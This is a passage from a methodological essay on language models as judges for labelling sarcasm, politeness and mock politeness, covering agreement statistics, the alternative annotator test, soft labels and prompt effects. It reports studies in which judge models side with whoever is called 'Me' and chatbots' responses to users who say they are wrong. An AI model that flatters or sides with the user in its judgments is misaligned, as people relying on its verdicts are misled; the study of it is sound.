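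Both groups had by far their lowest alpha on sarcasm. But people's ratings differed by slightly more points on political leaning than on sarcasm. Alpha, like kappa, depends on the mix of labels, and it falls when all the ratings are similar.

If alpha uses squared differences, the typical gap is √(2 × variance of the ratings × (1 − alpha)). I calculated the estimates above by applying this formula to the published standard deviations.

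The sarcasm ratings clustered near 4, with an average of 3.75 for people. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.11 with a standard deviation of 0.31, which is what one would get from rating 89% of the texts 4 and the rest 5. The texts were supposed to range from sincere to openly sarcastic, but the raters evidently saw few clear contrasts. More plainly sincere texts would have raised alpha, even if people had disagreed just as much about the difficult ones. The 0.25 is therefore partly a result of the choice of texts. (A gap of 1.3 points on a five-point scale is still large.)

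These alphas also don't show whether the models agreed with the people. Bojić and colleagues compared the two groups only by their average ratings, and found no significant difference for sarcasm (3.75 for people and 3.89 for models). But if people rate one text 5 and another 3, and a model does the reverse, their averages are equal even though they disagree about both texts. The models' average also combines very different ratings, since GPT-4 averaged 4.36 and Gemini 3.19.

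GPT-4 did not even agree well with itself. Over three days, its sarcasm ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.99 for sentiment. (This measure is 1 if the ratings never change, but like alpha it falls when the texts all get similar ratings.)

### When a judge and two people have the same kappa

Researchers often test whether a judge is as good as a person by comparing the kappa between the judge and a person with the kappa between two people. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study of how chatbots respond when users tell them they are wrong. They collected 32,340 replies from 14 models and had Llama 3.3 70B label each one. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second labelled 100 of those.

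| Label | Judge and first expert (kappa) | Two experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the original claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Whose authority the reply relies on | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Whether it validates or resists the user | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| What support it offers | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Whether it apologises | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The hardest label was the first, which records whether a chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Polite wording is a poor guide to this label. One chatbot told a user "You are right!", repeated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and apologised for the error. The correct label is "maintained", because the claim is unchanged. Another replied that the Wall did not exactly fall in November 1989 but opened then. The published label is "modified", although a reader who cares mainly about the date might choose "maintained".

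On this label, the judge matched the experts on only 44.9% of the replies they agreed on, even though it appears to do almost as well as a second expert. On the other three layers of the scheme, it matched them on between 84% and 96% of such replies.

Such a difference can exist even when the kappas are similar, because kappa does not measure the direction of the errors. Suppose two people and a judge decide whether each of 100 replies keeps or softens its claim.

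| Person A | Person B | Replies | Judge: keeps | Judge: softens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Keeps | Softens | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Softens | Keeps | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Softens | Softens | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The two people agree with each other on 80 replies, and the judge agrees with each of them on 80. All three kappas are 0.60. The two people's disagreements cancel out, so each of them finds 50 softened claims. The judge's errors are all missed softened claims, so it finds only 30. A researcher who looked only at the kappas would conclude that the judge could replace either person, and would then underestimate how often chatbots soften their claims.

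Alnasser and colleagues' two kappas also come from different samples. The experts agreed on 69 of their 100 shared replies, and the judge matched them on 44.9% of those, or 31. Even if it sided with the first expert on all 31 disputed replies, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100. It matched the first expert on 71% of the full 320, so it must have done better on the 220 replies that the second expert did not see. A fair comparison would calculate both kappas on the same 100 replies.

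The judge mostly differed from the experts over how much a chatbot had revised its claim. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge gave the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. One of the study's main results is that chatbots maintained their claim in 65% of replies, and the judge labelled another 18% "modified". The combined figure of 83% is more trustworthy than the 65% because the judge often got the distinction between "maintained" and "modified" wrong.

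On the question of whose authority a reply relies on, the judge agreed with the first expert more than the second expert did. Agreement between two people is therefore not an upper limit on how well a judge can agree with one of them. A judge can easily match the first person better than the second person does if the second is less careful or reads the instructions differently.

An average over several labels can also hide a low score on one of them. GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers tried as a second judge, had the same average kappa as Llama (0.67), but its kappa was only 0.40 on the label for what happened to the claim. Higher kappas on other labels raised its average.

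### Three models against students and an expert

A judge can also look good because the people it competes with did badly. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied evaluative language in transcripts of TED talks. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled whole talks, with two students per talk, and a senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences. They first decided whether a sentence was evaluative at all. If it was, they chose among three categories:

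- **Affect:** the speaker's feelings, as in "grateful";
- **Judgement:** an evaluation of people's character or behaviour, as in "unfair";
- **Appreciation:** an evaluation of things or performances, as in "boring".

Three models labelled sentences with the same categories. The table shows average values of Krippendorff's alpha.

| Who agrees with whom | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
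|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 30B with the senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large with the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

In all three categories, every model agreed with the senior researcher more than the students agreed with each other. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that models can outperform non-expert annotators on some labels. This is true of these students, but they set a low standard because they were not native speakers of English and did not discuss their disagreements before submitting their labels. The study also has no second expert, so it is unclear whether an alpha of 0.4 with the senior researcher is good or poor.

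The models' errors matter more for anyone interested in criticism, because the models found only 16% to 22% of the sentences in Judgement, the category that covers criticism of people. They found 84% to 90% of the Affect sentences, partly because they overused that label, including for many sentences from the other two categories. A model can therefore miss about four in five evaluations of people and still score better than the students.

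### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a more direct comparison. They ask whether a judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the judge, and what share chose the same label as the person left out.
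3. The researcher counts how often the judge was at least as close to the others as that person was, and how often the person was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's result, because human labels cost more, and tests whether the judge's result is significantly higher than what remains.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

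The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. For ratings on a scale, the researcher measures the size of the difference instead of counting exact matches.

Suppose three crowd workers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, label 100 remarks as sarcastic or not.

| Human labels | Remarks | Judge gives the majority's label | Judge gives the other label |
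|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Ana differs from the others | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben differs from the others | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Cleo differs from the others | 11 | 10 | 1 |

We first leave out Ben and compare his labels and the judge's with Ana's and Cleo's. On 14 remarks, the judge agreed with Ana and Cleo but Ben did not, so the judge was closer. On the 10 remarks where the judge contradicted all three people, Ben was closer. The other 76 are ties, including every remark on which Ana and Cleo disagreed, since either label then matches one of them. The judge was at least as close as Ben on 14 + 76 = 90 remarks, and Ben was at least as close as the judge on 10 + 76 = 86.

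| Person left out | Judge at least as close | Person at least as close | Person's result minus 10 points | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 98% | 88% | 0.28 | No win |
| Ben | 90% | 86% | 76% | 0.003 | Judge wins |
| Cleo | 90% | 90% | 80% | 0.014 | Judge wins |

The judge's wins over Ben and Cleo both remain significant after the correction for three tests, so it beats two of the three annotators and passes. Without the allowance it would beat none of them, because its lead over Ben is too small to be significant and it only ties with Cleo.

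The allowance matters as much in real data. Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they varied the allowance for four of the models, nearly all failed when it was below 5 points and nearly all passed when it was above 30. A researcher should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

With the suggested allowances, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, though sometimes only after the researchers added examples to the prompt. None of the datasets is about sarcasm or politeness. In the closest one, experts rated how well replies support queer teenagers who ask for help. Every model passed on whether a reply was sensitive but failed on four of the other nine questions, which often needed more emotional understanding or context.

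### What a judge can get wrong and still pass

In the example, the judge contradicted a unanimous panel ten times. If 12 of the 70 unanimous remarks had been labelled sarcastic and all ten errors were among them, the judge would have found only 2 of those 12 and still passed with the same numbers. The test measures how often the judge is further from the group than a person is, but not whether its errors are all of one kind.

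Something similar happened in a dataset of machine-written summaries. Experts rated the summaries' consistency with the original articles from 1 to 5, and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly 5s passed the test for consistency, while more capable models that used the scale more widely did much worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, which would help with sarcasm and hints.

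In simulations, a model also passed more easily when the annotators were less reliable, because erratic annotators are easy to beat. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and using a smaller allowance when they agree poorly. For example, a judge could beat the TED-talk students without being good enough to use.

Finally, the test rewards a judge for siding with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their scoring always gives the majority label. If two people find a remark polite and one finds it insulting, the ideal answer is "polite", which leaves out the third person's reading. The researchers suggest adjustments for subjective tasks, such as giving more weight to items that a single annotator flags. Someone who wants to know how many people would feel insulted needs a judge that predicts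 how people's readings split.

### Predicting the spread of answers

A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each rating. Six observers rated one reply in the sarcasm corpus 5, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 3, so its soft label is a third for rating 3, a sixth each for 2, 4, 5 and 6, and zero for 1. A judge can try to predict this distribution instead of a single rating.

The 2025 edition of LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements), a competition for research teams, tested systems against annotators who disagree. Systems predicted the distribution of annotators' answers to each item in one task and each annotator's individual answer in the other. Two of the four datasets were the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus and the irony corpus MultiPICo.

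For sarcasm, the organisers scored predicted distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If a system predicts that all six observers will answer 4, the ratings have to move by 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and 1 points, for a distance of 7/6, or 1.17. If it predicts two 3s, two 4s and two 5s, only three ratings have to move, by one point each, and the distance falls to 0.5 because the prediction gets some of the disagreement right.

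In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) entered LeWiDi-2025 with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that they did not train on the data. They came fifth of 15 teams at predicting distributions of answers and sixth of 11 at predicting individual annotators' answers. For sarcasm, their predicted ratings were off by almost a point on average (a distance of 0.93). For irony, the predicted share of "ironic" answers was off by about 23 percentage points.

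They submitted results that combined ten of the model's answers, averaging the predicted distributions and taking a majority vote on each annotator's answer. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which works well in mathematics. The model answers the same question ten times, splitting its reasoning into steps. A second model grades each step as great, okay or bad, and the answer with the best average grade is selected.

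The table shows results on the competition's training data; lower numbers are better. The simple baseline ignores the text. For every item, it predicts the same average distribution and each annotator's most common answer.

| Method | Sarcasm: distribution | Irony: distribution | Sarcasm: individuals | Irony: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 1.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| One answer | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
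| Ten answers, combined | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Best of ten, chosen by a model | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Best of ten, chosen with the answer known | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Best-of-N sampling hardly improved on a single answer, although the same procedure raised the share of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems by 14 and 18 percentage points. The last row shows that much better predictions were often among the ten, but the grading model could not identify them. (Nobody could reach that row in practice, because some of those predictions were just lucky.)

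Ruiz and colleagues noticed that the model's reasoning was vaguer here than in mathematics. A grader can check a step in a calculation, but a step such as "some readers may find this sarcastic" is true of almost any ambiguous reply and supports a prediction of 20% as well as one of 60%. The researchers suspect training is part of the cause, since developers reward reasoning models mainly for solving problems in mathematics, code and science.

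Combining the ten answers helped because it cancelled some of the random error. It helped most on items where the answers varied widely, which were also the items the model predicted worst. Without any human labels, a researcher can run a judge several times and send the items with the most varied predictions to human annotators.

The results for individuals are less encouraging. Qwen3-32B got 43% of the individual irony labels wrong, while the baseline got only 30% wrong. Knowing how often a person calls replies ironic predicted their labels better than having the model read the reply. The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because it took each person's most common answer from the same data. But the gap is large, and it fits the different thresholds for sarcasm that the Yoruba annotators described.

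### Opinion or error

The usual argument for keeping disagreement is that a majority vote can erase a legitimate reading. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the causes of disagreement into the text, the task and the annotators. Some texts have more than one reasonable interpretation. Some differences between annotators are systematic, as when members of a community labelled language about gangs differently from academics. If most annotators are outsiders, the majority label will be the outsiders' reading, and a judge that matches it perfectly will reproduce their misunderstandings.

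But people also make mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose this rate held for a yes-or-no label such as "sarcastic". Two people with identical views would then disagree on 25% of items, because comparing them would be like asking one person twice. If half of the answers were "yes", their kappa would be 0.5. Several of the human kappas in this section are close to that, so a low kappa alone doesn't prove that people see the remarks differently.

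A soft label does not distinguish differences in judgment from annotation errors. If one of four annotators labels a remark insulting, the soft label is 25%, whether that person found it insulting or clicked the wrong button. A judge that learns to predict soft labels exactly will also reproduce the errors in them.

Keeping each person's labels separate doesn't solve the problem either. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 English datasets, one of them about politeness. The algorithms did worse on people who disagreed more with the other annotators, but not significantly worse on people who had supplied fewer ratings. The researchers worry that such systems will serve people with unpopular opinions badly. They may be right, but careless annotators also disagree with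 the others and are hard to predict, and the study can't separate the two groups.

Asking annotators to label some remarks twice would help show how firm their judgments are. Someone who calls the same remark insulting both times probably means it, while someone who changes their answer may have slipped or may be undecided. With 200 remarks and six annotators, repeating 50 remarks raises the annotation cost by 25%. The repeated labels also give a fairer standard for the judge, since no one should expect it to agree with annotators more often than they agree with themselves.

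Reading the disagreements also helps, because it can show what caused them. In the TED talks, one student labelled "And I remember we got really badly lost" as not evaluative, despite the word "badly". Imamovic and colleagues attribute this to tiredness or inattention, and think a short discussion would have resolved it. Another disagreement came from the design of the task. A speaker said that biologists get "furious" because there is "absolutely" no evidence of life beyond Earth, and each student labelled a different half of the sentence. Splitting long sentences into clauses would avoid this.

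One student read the sentence "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do" as a comment on an event, and the other read it as implied criticism of a person. The researchers side with the second student, but because the criticism is only implied, another listener could reasonably miss it. If the two students had discussed the sentence until they agreed, the dataset would contain a single label with no sign of their disagreement, and a judge that preferred the other reading would be marked wrong.

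## How the prompt changes the labels

A model can label the same remark differently when only the prompt changes. To learn what a change does, researchers have to keep the model and the texts fixed and alter one part of the prompt at a time. They can add labelled examples, a persona or a definition, ask for more reasoning, or change how the prompt refers to the people in a conversation.

### Labelled examples

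In 2026, Mehrotra and colleagues gave eight models the same POPQUORN texts with three prompts. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question and the rating scale. The few-shot prompt added ten randomly chosen texts with their ratings. The persona prompt told the model to answer as someone of the annotator's gender, age and education. The table shows the average error across demographic groups, in percentage points.

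| Model | Politeness: zero-shot | Politeness: few-shot | Politeness: persona | Offensiveness: zero-shot | Offensiveness: few-shot | Offensiveness: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 18.7 | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 6.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 41.4 |
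| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 14.5 | 28.9 | 5.3 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 45.9 | 21.2 | 64.3 |
| Average | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 28.9 | 13.1 | 34.6 |

Mehrotra and colleagues count the few-shot prompt as best or tied for seven of the eight models on each task. For politeness, this is true of coverage but not of error. The few-shot prompt had the smallest error for only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3 8B, while the zero-shot and persona prompts were each best for three. The whole average gain came from Haiku, whose error fell from 15.5 to 6.0 points, since the other seven models averaged 8.0 points with either prompt.

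For offensiveness, adding rated comments to the prompt clearly helped every model except Claude Opus 4.6, probably by showing the models how people use the scale. Men gave the comments an average rating of 1.77 and women 1.58, so most ratings must have been low. If the errors are shares of ratings above a cutoff, people put 32% of the comments above it, while Mistral Large 3 put nearly all of them there without examples and about two thirds with ten. The models' politeness ratings were already closer to people's without examples, so there was less to correct.

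The prompt that produces the most accurate individual labels may produce less accurate averages. On the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, gpt-oss-120b matched 70.8% of the human labels with the few-shot prompt and 70.5% with the zero-shot one, a difference of about three labels in 999. But its average error across ethnic groups was 17.2 points with the few-shot prompt and 11.6 with the zero-shot one. Presumably the few-shot errors were more often in the same direction, so fewer cancelled out.

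### Personas

Compared with the zero-shot prompt, a persona reduced the politeness error for four models and increased it for the other four. For offensiveness, it reduced the error for two models and increased it for six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest drop in politeness error, from 12.0 to 6.6 points, but personas made its offensiveness ratings worse.

A persona didn't help GPT-5.2 with the group whose views it represented worst, which is where personas are supposed to help. When Mehrotra and colleagues told it to answer as annotators aged 50 and over, its error for them rose slightly, from 27.9 to 28.4 points for offensiveness and from 11.5 to 12.9 for politeness. Asking for an observer's view of sarcasm hadn't helped Jang and Frassinelli's models either.

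A persona prompt contains both information about the annotator and an instruction to play a character. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by pairing each text with a randomly chosen persona. If the ratings shifted as much as they do with the annotator's real details, the role-play would be causing the shift rather than the information about the annotator.

### A definition of mock politeness

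A definition of "mock politeness" might help a judge, since ordinary speakers rarely use the term. Two studies of Chinese dialogue tested this in 2026 and got different results.

In February, Zhang and colleagues gave six models four versions of their prompt. One had only instructions, one added an example of each class, one added definitions, and one added both. There were 100 dialogues, so each counts for one percentage point.

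| Model | Instructions only | Examples | Definitions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 86% | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen-Max | 72% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 78% | 87% | 78% | 87% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 86% | 81% | 91% | 86% |
| Kimi-k2-preview | 82% | 78% | 85% | 88% |

Definitions alone raised accuracy for three models, made no difference to one and lowered it slightly for two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pragmatic knowledge significantly improves recognition, but the gains are small for a test of this size. Qwen-Max had the largest, a net gain of seven dialogues, but the published totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if seven answers improved and none got worse (p = 0.02), but a plausible one if ten improved and three got worse (p = 0.09).

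The evidence for using definitions and examples together is better. Five models did better with both than with instructions alone, and none did worse. Definitions should also keep models from mistaking mock politeness for politeness, and Kimi made that error less often when the prompt contained them.

Adding only examples to the prompt lowered GPT-5.1's score by eleven points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the style of the examples may not have matched the test dialogues. The labels may also have made it harder for the model to tell open impoliteness from mock politeness. The example of open impoliteness comes from a palace drama, where the Empress reminds a junior consort that she is a concubine after all. The prompt labels the remark "impolite", but it contains no openly rude word and the prompt itself describes the scene as sarcasm, so a model could reasonably call it mock polite.

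In October, Kang and colleagues added a definition to the prompt for 216 hidden multiple-choice questions from ZhenhuanBench. Accuracy fell for all three models they tested.

| Model | Without the definition | With the definition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 65.7% | 61.1% | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 40.7% | 29.2% | −11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 59.3% | 43.5% | −15.8 |

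Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the untrained Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy when the prompt included the definition. Over 62 runs without the definition, its accuracy ranged from 34.3% to 41.7%. With the definition, it was barely above the 27% expected from guessing. Gemma's drop is less certain because it amounts to only ten questions.

The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues asked for the label that their prompt defined. Only 42 of Kang and colleagues' 216 questions asked for a politeness label, while the rest asked what a speaker intended or what a listener concluded. Accuracy on these questions rose sharply when the prompt included an analyst's commentary, which could explain what a particular consort was insinuating in a way that a general definition can't.

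The definitions also differ. Zhang and colleagues defined all three classes and said mock politeness involves "a mismatch between politeness and impoliteness". Kang and colleagues defined only mock politeness, as "a polite wrapper around an impolite intent" (their English translation). Without a matching description of sincere politeness, a model may start to label sincere compliments as mock politeness. Their definition adds that listeners "usually understand but cannot expose the attack on the spot". That is not true of the consort who took the congratulation at court as sincere, so the definition could mislead a model on the questions about listeners.

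Two of Kang and colleagues' three models were versions of one small model, while Zhang and colleagues tested larger commercial models. The trained version of the small model was especially sensitive to its prompt. On the same hidden questions, it scored 59.3% with the ordinary prompt and 74.5% with the output format used in its training, so any unfamiliar text might have lowered its score.

Neither comparison perfectly isolates the effect of the definition. Zhang and colleagues' basic prompt called the model a "classifier", while their other three called it an "expert". A cleaner experiment would give the same models both definitions on the 148 politeness-label questions in ZhenhuanBench's public and hidden sets. The losses would probably be due to the task if both definitions helped there, or to the wording if only Zhang and colleagues' definition did.

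### More reasoning

Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Kang and colleagues varied this setting for three models on ZhenhuanBench's public questions. The scores cover all four tasks, including the descriptions of listeners' reactions.

| Model | Off | Low | Medium or high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.4 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
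| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.6 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 52.1 |

When reasoning was raised from off to the maximum setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained ten points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 12.8), while Qwen3.8-Max showed no significant change. Qwen3.8-Max went from five points ahead of DeepSeek to six points behind. A leaderboard that tests each model at one setting can't show this reversal, so a developer choosing between the two would need to compare them at the setting they plan to use.

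In chain-of-thought prompting, a model is told to write out its reasoning before it answers. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments of texts such as translations, summaries and dialogues. Where possible, they gave the models the human annotators' instructions. They then added "Let's think step by step" for nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

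Asking a model to reason had inconsistent effects, even for a single model. Reasoning raised Llama 3.1 70B's kappa from 0.46 to 0.92 when it judged which of two answers followed an instruction, with the wrong answer written to fool a judge. Reasoning lowered its kappa from 0.38 to 0.10 when it judged a model's explanations of whether one sentence followed from another. Both tasks involve logic, so the subject of a task doesn't reliably predict whether reasoning will help. Bavaresco and colleagues also tried labelled examples and reworded instructions on three datasets that the models found hard, again without consistent gains.

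None of the 20 datasets measures politeness or sarcasm, and all of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest evidence on pragmatic labels is that best-of-N sampling, choosing among ten reasoned answers, barely improved predictions about sarcasm and irony. Developers can't assume that more reasoning will improve a judge, but DeepSeek's ten-point gain makes the setting worth testing.

### Calling one person "Me"

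Changing a prompt can affect a model's verdict even if the instructions stay the same. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation* (2026), Farzi, Dietz and Carton showed models quarrels between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack, and asked whose behaviour was more problematic. In some versions, they replaced one editor's username with "Me" in the speaker labels and answer options, and left everything else unchanged. They also ran each version without the final message, which contained the attack. The table shows how often four models blamed the attacker.

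| Person called "Me" | Attack shown | Attack hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.7% | 48.2% |
| The attacker | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Another editor | 70.5% | 54.8% |

Calling the attacker "Me" reduced the blame by an average of 8 to 10 points, even though the attacker's words were the same. With the attack shown, the drop was 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18 for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 3 for Mistral 7B and 2 for GPT-4.1 mini. The effect on any one model can therefore be far from the average, and all four models are now old.

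Farzi and colleagues link the effect to sycophancy, since the models seem to side with the narrator. They note that the models' ability to detect an attack hardly changed, and conclude that more subjective judgments are more vulnerable. But the detection question had only "Yes" and "No" as answers, while the questions about blame and about who made the attack also offered "Me", and the models may simply have avoided that option. Accuracy still fell by about 6 points on the question of who made the attack, even though that question is fairly factual.

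Results for the other editors also suggest that the models avoided "Me". In two-person conversations, calling the innocent person "Me" raised accuracy in identifying a visible attacker by 13 points, because a model that avoids "Me" has only the right answer left. The gain disappeared in conversations with six people.

Farzi and colleagues could test this explanation by asking a yes-or-no question about each person's behaviour, or by replacing the username with a neutral label such as "Speaker A". Using a neutral label would also show whether replacing the username is itself confusing, since other editors might still address "Me" by the old username.

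Whatever the cause, the effect matters for people who ask a chatbot whether a message in their own argument was rude. A developer can check for it by running the judge on the same transcript once with each person as the narrator. If the verdict changes, something other than the transcript affected it.

### How the prompt changes research conclusions

Small changes in wording may matter less than all this suggests. According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2025) tried 100 versions of a prompt for one rating task, from 32 words in telegraphic style to 563 words of Shakespearean prose. The wording had little effect on the ratings' correlation with the measure they were checked against. However, a prompt that raised every rating by the same amount would leave that correlation unchanged.

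Prompts can also affect comparisons between groups of texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including two on the politeness of online requests. They used 18 models and 199 prompts, with at least five prompts per task. With the resulting 13 million labels, they tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether texts containing a certain word receive a label more often than other texts. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels gave a different result from the human labels on whether a difference was significant or on its direction.

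The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Guessing would be wrong 62.5% of the time under the study's rule for random conclusions, so even the smallest models did better than guessing.

The 31% includes some cases where human and model labels give almost the same evidence. If human labels give p = 0.04 and a model's labels give p = 0.06, for example, the conclusions count as opposite. When p-values were near 0.05, the error rate approached 70%. Baumann and colleagues also assumed that the human labels had no errors, which is doubtful for the politeness tasks, where Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.26 and 0.38.

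The term "LLM hacking" comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. Someone who tried all the models and prompts in the study could find a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences. This is partly due to the number of attempts. The 18 models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and that many independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The real tests are not independent because they use the same texts, but the calculation shows why readers need to know how many combinations a researcher tried.

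Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, so no type of prompt was much less error-prone than another on average. This is compatible with the other results, because two prompts may still give different p-values for the same hypothesis, such as 0.03 and 0.08.

They recommend that researchers register the model and prompt before the analysis and report every combination they tried. They also found that using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%. Such a small sample misses many real differences, so this approach is mainly useful when a false discovery would be worse than a missed one.

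### Testing a prompt on new items

Trying several prompts is a reasonable way to find one whose labels agree well with people's. But if a researcher reports the best-scoring prompt's score on the same items used to choose it, that score is likely to be too high. Each prompt's score depends partly on luck, and the best-scoring prompt is likely to have had more luck than the rest.

Suppose every prompt has a true accuracy of 80% and the prompts make their errors independently. The table shows the average score of the highest-scoring prompt.

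| Prompts tried | Winner's score on 100 items | Winner's score on 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 85% | 82% |
| 20 | 87% | 84% |
| 100 | 89% | 85% |

The winning prompt's expected accuracy on new items is 80% in every case. In practice, different prompts for one model often fail on the same items, so the inflation is usually smaller than in the table.

Doubao's 91% with definitions is probably too high, because it is the best of 24 results that Zhang and colleagues obtained on the same 100 dialogues. Mehrotra and colleagues likewise chose each model's prompt for their corrected estimates by its coverage, which they calculated from all the human ratings. A researcher with only 200 ratings could not have chosen prompts this way, though the correction works with any prompt.

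Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend a procedure with separate items for three steps:

1. **Explore:** write and revise prompts on one set of labelled items.
2. **Select:** compare the best candidates on a second set and choose one.
3. **Evaluate:** run the chosen prompt on a third set and report that score.

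The labelled examples in a few-shot prompt must stay out of the test set, or the model will have seen some of the answers. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand how much agreement their study needs. Researchers can then stop revising a prompt once it reaches that level, which lowers the risk of fitting it to the quirks of one set of items.

The procedure needs many labelled remarks when a label is rare. If 10% of 300 labelled remarks are sarcastic, three equal sets contain only about ten sarcastic remarks each, too few to measure recall precisely. The researcher can write the prompt from the definitions alone, compare only two or three versions on a small set, and keep most of the labelled remarks for the final test.
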